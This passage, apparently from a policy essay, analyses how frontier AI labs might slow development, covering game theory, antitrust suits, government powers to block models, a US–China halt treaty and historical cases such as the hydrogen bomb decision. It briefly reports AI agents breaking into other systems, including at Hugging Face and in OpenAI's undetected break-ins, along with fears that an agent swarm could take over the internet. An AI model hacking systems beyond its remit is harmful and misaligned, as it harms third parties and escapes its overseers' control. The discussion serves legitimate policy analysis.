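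Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. The break-in at Hugging Face had also shown him what a swarm of badly behaved agents would try, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Both reasons make going ahead look riskier. Under the theory, an alarming incident that everyone can see could push several companies towards waiting at once.

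The theory also explains why their words are weak evidence. Alder is better off by 50.2 when Birch waits, whether or not Alder waits. An executive who plans to race therefore has as much reason to praise restraint as one who means it. Berkowitz adds that the companies may also have wanted to avoid harsher rules, since Congress was under pressure to act before the November elections. That evening David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the leading companies.

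OpenAI and Anthropic have since done some of what Sacks asked, and Anthropic's late start to pretraining may not have hurt it much. Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on Amodei's second essay, *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay and the new waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors do not appear to have penalized the company for falling behind. If investors or customers reward caution, the payoff from waiting is higher than in the example.

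A slowdown can also favor the company that proposes it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. If all companies slow equally, the leader stays in front. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy instead requires the leader to stop while its rival catches up. Amodei has not offered to do this, and wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety without sacrificing commercial advantage. His proposal may still be right, but a rival in second place has good reason to examine its terms.

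### An agreement to wait may be illegal

Alder and Birch could escape their dilemma by signing a contract to wait. But in the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on agreements to limit output. Although either company may decide on its own to slow down, the two would risk breaking the law by promising each other not to improve their products too quickly, even if both sincerely fear a catastrophe.

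Four consumers filed the first lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, and they want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible victims as paying subscribers, who would get slower improvements for their money.

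The complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk and the decision to proceed as proof of intent.

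The companies can answer that four people praising an essay is not an agreement, and that nobody named a pace, a date or a penalty. That seems a strong answer to the evidence from 12 September, but a less complete one for the weeks of private talks, whose content is not public. A good motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, and the Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

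Much other cooperation is safer. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computers for safety work, common standards and an agreed pause when a model breaches a safety threshold. Of these, the pause most directly raises the problem of restricted output. Exchanging development schedules could also reveal sensitive commercial information. Felstead thinks that even a groundless fear of prosecution can deter useful cooperation, and proposes legal safe harbours modelled on those for joint research. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause, he warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) that antitrust law might prevent it.

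AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can slow down together. The Trump administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold properly structured safety talks without an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests.

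The critics are probably right about sharing tests and incident reports. Their case is weaker for an agreement on pace, which is needed to resolve the dilemma but is also the most legally suspect. If the companies respond to the lawsuit by talking less, each will again have to guess what the others will do, and in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range a pessimistic guess is enough to start a race. A law that imposed the same wait on every company, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed, would avoid the problem because companies could follow it without making an agreement with each other.

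### How much of the lead a slowdown uses up

Suppose Alder and Birch find a lawful way to wait, but a third company abroad keeps going. Alder and Birch can then wait without losing their market position only until the third company catches up. Amodei accepts this limit. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he writes that pacing within democracies can't exceed the American lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, without creating a serious risk to national security. Berkowitz also observes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

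Anthropic's essay about AI leadership in 2028 calls the democracies' lead in compute substantial and says their main task is to avoid squandering it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and that concrete safety rules would reduce this advantage by perhaps 1% to 2%, to about 9.8 times. That is a good reply to anyone who says safety tests would lose the United States its lead, but it doesn't settle whether the lead would survive a slowdown of months. The Astral Codex Ten essay also points out that most people who want a full pause want China to pause too.

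Measured in time, the lead is much shorter. Amodei estimates it at six to twelve months. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, they would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead, assuming that the finished models were delayed by the full six weeks and Chinese developers kept their pace. But some of the Chinese developers' progress comes from studying American models and training on their answers, so slower American progress could slow them too, though no one knows by how much.

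By a rough estimate from Gan's model, a common rule that is allowed to delay arrival by at most 12 months lowers the risk from 75% to 47%, which is a large improvement but still a terrible level of risk.

### Amodei and Lifland on how much time is enough

Amodei thinks a useful slowdown can fit within the lead. He considers the 2023 call for a pause premature because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. He thinks they can learn a lot from today's models. In his September essay he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. In his November essay he went further, saying the right choices could make the risks "very small".

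Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He welcomes Amodei's embedded evaluators, mandatory testing and waiting periods, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI helping them. The American lead is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

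Lifland also estimates how much delay Anthropic's measures would cause. In his group's modelling, the late start to pretraining causes a median delay of only two to three days because other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait causes a longer delay because it applies to every new model. If used throughout the takeoff, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the legal wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

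Amodei and Lifland disagree less than their argument suggests. Amodei's plan includes coordination with China as its third step, and he never says that a domestic slowdown alone would make the risk very small. Lifland infers that view from how little the November essay says about other countries. Lifland also accepts that if negotiations fail and China is determined to race, American companies should resume work, as slowly as they can without losing.

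Lifland and Amodei differ most over how long alignment will take, which nobody has measured. Gan's results fit Lifland's view, since the common rule that brings the risk down to about 6% delays arrival by 51 months, far longer than any estimate of the lead. This agreement counts for less because the model takes its main figures from Lifland's own organisation. The results also support Amodei's more modest claim that a year could greatly reduce the risk, but not his stronger one, which requires either faster alignment progress than the model assumes or a much lower starting risk.

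Amodei and Lifland disagree about what to do first. Amodei rejects a pause, while Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China joined in, the pause would have achieved something that companies can't achieve by slowing down only as much as their lead allows. If it didn't, a three-month pause for talks would have used up a quarter to a half of a six-to-twelve-month lead, leaving the companies less room to slow down afterwards.

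## What governments can block or delay

A law could make every frontier company wait without rivals having to agree, but few governments have that power. Officials in several places can require AI companies to report what they are doing or test their models, and some can delay a release or withdraw a model from sale. No law in the European Union, the United States or China clearly lets an official forbid a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous.

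| What officials can do | Law | Who holds the power | Trigger | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require reports | California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; the attorney general can sue | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; the main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Companies publish safety frameworks |
| Require reports | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Much the same | Not yet in force |
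| Require tests | EU AI Act, since August 2025 | European Commission | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Companies notify, test and document |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | EU AI Act, since August 2026 | European Commission | A breach, or a serious risk across the EU | No withdrawal publicly known |
| Delay a launch | China's generative AI measures, since August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China | A public service that could influence opinion | Hundreds of services registered |
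| Suspend foreign access | US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department | A national security finding | Two Claude models went offline in June 2026 |
| Forbid a training run | No clear power | – | – | – |

### Reports and tests

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also summarize for the state, normally every three months, its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

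The duty to follow the framework gives a company's own stopping rule some legal force. If a company has promised to halt development at a certain threshold and doesn't, California's attorney general can sue. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework.

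New York's RAISE Act will require a similar framework and incident reports within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban when she signed the bill in December, which left the state with reporting requirements but no power to block a release.

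Congress could still override both states. The White House has proposed this, but AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. A bipartisan House bill, the Great American AI Act, would suspend conflicting state laws for three years in exchange for light federal rules. According to the consultancy Enterprise DNA, disputes over that suspension have stalled the bill.

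The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, so the Commission should hear of a planned run before the model is finished. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The amendments that EU institutions negotiated in 2026 mainly postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and did not change these powers.

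The Act does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market. A voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the Commission's power is ultimately over the European market. A company forced to withdraw a model there could still sell it and train its successor in the United States.

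China has the firmest control before launch. A company must pass a security assessment and register its chatbot before offering it to the public. The assessment is largely about content, and companies test their models on thousands of questions, many about politically forbidden subjects. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say. The rules exempt research and anything a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they don't require approval for training or internal use. Chinese officials probably also have informal ways to stop a company.

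### The letter that took two models offline

The United States has no licensing law for AI, but it has taken the most forceful action against a frontier model so far. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026 ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

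The government was reportedly worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) says the models were offline for more than two weeks before access gradually returned. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained the controls, even when it lifted them.

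The legal basis is uncertain too. According to an analysis in Just Security, the department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters about chips bound for China. It is less clear that someone who queries a hosted model has received an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. A Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled information users might get from them. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible and the facts murky. The order lasted less than three weeks, which gave the courts little time to settle the question.

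Commerce officials had a real decision point. They could act within hours, nobody at Anthropic could overrule them, and everyone could see that the models were gone. But they had published no criterion for acting beforehand and gave no reason afterwards. Zafar notes that the restrictions followed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic's customers could not tell whether the order was about safety or about the dispute with the Pentagon.

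The letter covered foreign employees but did not forbid training. Frontier companies have many foreign employees, so a similar order about an unfinished model could keep much of the research staff from working on it. This would slow a training run without banning it.

### Vetting by invitation

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order's third section required the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, then design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify for review. Participating developers could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before release.

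The same section states that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a clause quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Another article in Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed a licence without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt.

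Officials finished the White House's AI vetting framework by 1 August and went over it with companies three days later. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The plan will exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026). This does little harm if open models are much weaker than closed ones, but if they catch up, the plan will not cover capable models whose release nobody can undo.

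Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre can tell a company what it found, but these agreements give it no power to block a model.

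Critics on the right and the left doubt that the new system is voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI hoped such a process would not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. The same day, The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as an involuntary approval system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later said the same of the August framework.

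They have a point, because a company that declines a voluntary review knows that the Commerce Department can send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. But the only evidence is two episodes in June, before the framework existed. The government keeps the framework secret, so the public can't tell whether officials have since delayed GPT-6 Astra or any other model.

### Who can stop a release under the accord

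On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (The administration had just adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure that its models don't break into other systems.
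2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

None of the accord's four layers expressly gives anyone the power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest, since it could insist that a fault be fixed before launch, but directors could already delay a model before the accord. OpenAI's safety committee already has an explicit power to halt releases, which is more than the accord requires. The auditor can only report problems. No government official has a role in any layer.

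Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". He also said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole enterprise, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An overseer could embarrass a company that ignored the accord, but would need a statute to punish it. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

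The accord's controls apply during training, earlier in development than the European and Chinese rules. The accord also leaves open the possibility of making these controls law later. A company could make them enforceable sooner by including them in the framework it publishes in California, because the state's attorney general could then hold the company to them.

### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put defence contracts ahead of other orders, direct scarce materials and facilities to defence needs, and require companies to provide information. President Biden used the information power in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office.

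The rest of the act is mainly meant to get things made, so it is poorly suited to slowing anything down. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

A president could slow AI training indirectly by using the Defense Production Act to give defence work priority on the same chips. If the Pentagon claimed 30% of a company's computers to look for flaws in military software, a training run that would take 90 days on all of them would take about 129 days. The company could challenge the order in court if the military plainly did not need the computers. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them, so they are a poor basis for a lasting limit.

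Section 708 of the act may be more useful. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An approved agreement to pace AI development would answer much of the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*. But it would require an administration willing to declare that slower training helps defend the country, and the current administration has declared roughly the opposite.

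The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies to threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. Once the president declares an emergency, he can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This power could stop a foreign company from renting American computers or a foreign fund from paying for a data centre. Using it against an American company that trains its own model on chips in Texas would stretch the act's scope. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices would resist other broad readings.

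### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's November essay contains the clearest proposal for a legal power to forbid training. His law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. If a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its release, its internal use or its training (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secretive.

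The law would also set capability thresholds. In Parekh's summary, a company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. The plan also includes embedded evaluators in every frontier company and the 60 to 90 day wait. States could still pass stricter laws.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had given lawmakers a narrower proposal, a confidential draft bill that *Politico* obtained. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). The danger also had to be imminent, and critics accused Anthropic of setting an acceptable body count, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). That criticism is a little unfair, because SB 53 uses the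 same two figures to define a catastrophe.

The draft's bigger problem is that a threshold for the size of a harm also needs a probability. Suppose officials think a model has a one in ten chance of helping someone kill a million people. If the law lets them act only when such harm is likely, they can't block the model, even though the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. If the harm only has to be possible, they can block almost any very capable model. Requiring the danger to be imminent works especially badly for training, because a model that doesn't exist yet poses no immediate threat. Amodei's later wording avoids both problems by leaving "unacceptable" undefined, but Congress would have to define it or leave that to judges.

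OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, argues that democratic processes should settle the large choices about frontier AI and that only the federal government has the necessary intelligence and weapons expertise. In late November, Altman and Brockman added that companies should have to prove their safeguards before they cross each new limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. This would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas Amodei's blocking power would require officials to show that a model was too dangerous.

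Neither company's efforts have produced a law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to join them after seeing the consequences of inaction. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic.

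### Regulatory capture and the race with China

Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he described risk assessments, audits and the plan's other requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that such rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

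A fixed compliance cost does weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, and a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends all of its revenue. But Amodei's law would exempt the start-up. With a revenue limit like California's, the hardest-hit company would be one just above $500 million, which would spend about 4%. That is a real burden and might discourage a promising rival from growing past the limit, but it is not what Sacks described. VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and alter them. Anyone who uses that reply has to give up some of the exemption, which strengthens Sacks's complaint about costs.

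People who want regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Karpf objects more broadly to letting the industry regulate itself. The best remedy is for Congress to take ideas from the companies but choose the thresholds, penalties and testers without their involvement, which any company that wants binding rules should accept.

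The James Madison Institute fears the government more than the companies. If officials can stop a company from earning revenue on a finished model, they can demand concessions unrelated to safety, such as changes to what the model may say. The events of June make this the most serious objection. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but the August framework offers the public none of these.

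RANE argues that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. The effect on sales is plausible. After June, a bank in Madrid had to consider that a letter from Washington on a Friday evening could cut it off from its AI supplier. The effect on development is weaker, because a company's researchers can keep working with the model during a 30-day government test, so the American lead in capability need not shrink. Chinese companies already wait for approval before they launch at home, and they have still stayed within about a year of the leaders.

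A power to block training is different because it would directly reduce American companies' lead over China. Amodei proposes lengthening the lead at the same time through tighter export controls, a block on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, better protection for weights and algorithms, and action against distillation. If those measures added three months to a lead of six to twelve months, American companies could slow down by three months and keep the same lead. Nobody has shown that the measures would add that much, and some restricted goods have so far got past export controls. Amodei's plan therefore needs China to cooperate eventually, as he recognises.

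### A hotline, and what a halt would need

In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. This was a small step, and Amodei applauds it in a footnote to his November essay. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone in Washington called to explain.

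The hotline is useful only if the caller knows there is a problem, and OpenAI needed about two months to recognise its own agents' break-ins. The hotline doesn't oblige either government to stop anything. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, which Demis Hassabis has endorsed. Governments can easily sign up to that principle because it doesn't specify what they must do when control is in doubt.

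Supporters of a full halt have been more specific. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and colleagues work, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, as well as research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. The researchers admitted that the political will did not yet exist.

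Even a much milder treaty would need national laws behind it. An American president could sign an agreement to halt scaling but have no clear power to impose it on OpenAI. Amodei's blocking power, or something like it, would therefore be useful to people who want far more than he does. China's government could probably stop its own companies more easily, but the US government would want proof that it had.

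Inspectors would have to verify compliance, and many would be needed. Suppose they visit a random 10% of registered data centres each month. A site that trains a forbidden model for three months has a 73% chance (0.9³) of avoiding inspection. To have a 90% chance of visiting it at least once in that time, they would have to inspect about 54% of all registered sites every month. Continuous records from the chips could replace many of these visits if both governments trusted the equipment.

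Someone would also have to judge violations. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report to its board, which can refer a country to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China could each veto any punishment there, so the practical penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed training. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, that threat works only if each side discovers cheating quickly, so inspection would matter more than having a body to judge violations.

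The hardest clause to write may be the one on ending the halt. If the halt lapses unless both governments renew it, either can end it by doing nothing. If it continues until both agree to restart, the country that is behind can prolong it and use the time to catch up in chips. A scientific panel could advise on whether safety had improved enough, but it would need an agreed test of alignment, which doesn't exist.

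A first agreement might therefore run for a fixed term of perhaps three months, with inspections from the first day and a requirement that the two governments meet before it ends. Three months is far too short for the safety work Lifland has in mind, and the United States would lose part of its lead if China cheated. But both governments would gain some experience of stopping, and of checking that the other had stopped, before deciding on anything longer.

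## Six earlier decisions to stop or go ahead

The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from November 1958, although they had no treaty and no inspectors. Five other decisions about risky technology also left good enough records to compare with decisions about AI. In three of the six cases, the people in charge went ahead with the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger. In the other three, they stopped nuclear tests, gene splicing and an American supersonic airliner, at least for a while.

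### Los Alamos without a German bomb

The US government built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says that by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided a bomb was unlikely to succeed, but the Allies did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little Germany had done to build one.

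Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He already had doubts. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that in March 1944 the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had no bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file that made him out to be a spy. He showed that much of it was invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

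Rotblat wrote that the most common reason others stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He was writing some forty years later, having left himself, and may have judged them harshly.

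A few did ask the question aloud. In early 1945 Robert Wilson, who led one of the laboratory's divisions, put up notices for a meeting on the bomb's consequences. In *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 1982), he recalls that the director, Robert Oppenheimer, warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with security, then came and dominated the discussion. About twenty people attended. Oppenheimer pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and the group agreed that the delegates should know such a bomb existed. The scientists also suspected that the army would keep an untested bomb secret after the war, so they went back to work with a new reason, to get the bomb tested. By the first test, on 16 July, that reason had also lapsed, because the delegates had signed the UN Charter three weeks earlier.

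Only the president and a few officials, not Rotblat or Wilson, could have ended the project. By then they had made Japan the target, as Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* notes, and they seem never to have held a meeting on whether to stop. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through 1945 at $1.89 billion. Only about 4% of that went to Los Alamos, and most went to the factories that made uranium and plutonium. If half the physicists had walked out with Rotblat, the government would still have had the factories and a strong reason to replace the physicists.

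### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building "the Super", a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it, and they met over the last weekend of October to discuss the question.

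None of the eight advisers present would endorse the plan, although the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) gives a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They objected mainly because there was no limit to how large such a bomb could be, so it could be used to destroy whole populations. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge would need no inspectors, because a rival would have to test the weapon and existing instruments would very probably detect the test.

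The commissioners then split three to two against the bomb, as Lilienthal (1949) told President Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. One of the three, the physicist Henry Smyth, argued that a refusal would be "more easily reversed" than a decision to go ahead at full speed, a reason that applies to many such choices.

Support for the bomb grew over the next three months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and estimated that finding out whether it worked would cost $100 million to $200 million. Drawing on diaries and letters, the historians Galison and Bernstein describe how scientists who supported the bomb lobbied senators and officials while two of the commissioners who had opposed it began to waver. On 31 January 1950 a committee of three senior officials recommended going ahead.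 Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. By one account he asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to two later presidents, reconsidered the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that nobody had shown him the best one, which was to propose a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Each side could have watched for the other's tests from outside, as the Americans had just done, and theoretical work could have continued. This was close to what Fermi and Rabi had written, yet Bundy found no record that anyone asked them to explain it further. Truman had ordered everyone involved to keep the matter secret, so no outsider could take up the idea either. A poll around the time of the announcement found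 73% in favour of the bomb, but about half of those questioned would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

Stalin might well have refused the offer. Bundy found no sign of hesitation on the Soviet side, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. But the offer would probably have done the United States little harm. *What If Truman Hadn’t Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) reviews alternative timelines by Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory. The United States tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1952 and the Soviet Union in November 1955. York estimated that if the Americans had waited until a large Soviet test in August 1953 alarmed them, they would have had their own by 1955 or 1956. In the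 worst case, both countries would have got the hydrogen bomb at about the same time, when the United States had about 3,000 ordinary atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had 200. The summary of York's article, Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, calls the advisers' opposition "basically correct". Bundy accepted York's technical case, though he thought no president could have politically survived a Soviet lead.

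Truman's order also looked smaller than it was. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), published by the Truman Library, he directed the commission to "continue its work". Formally, the committee had recommended only finding out whether the bomb was feasible. It asked whether this "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" to come, a passage quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategy review that followed. The secretary of state had wanted to leave the decision on production for later, but dropped the point to satisfy the secretary of defence. Early in March Truman secretly ordered an all-out programme. Foster recalls in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman had left the commission and the Defense Department to decide the scale and speed of the work between them.

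### Nuclear tests stop for 34 months

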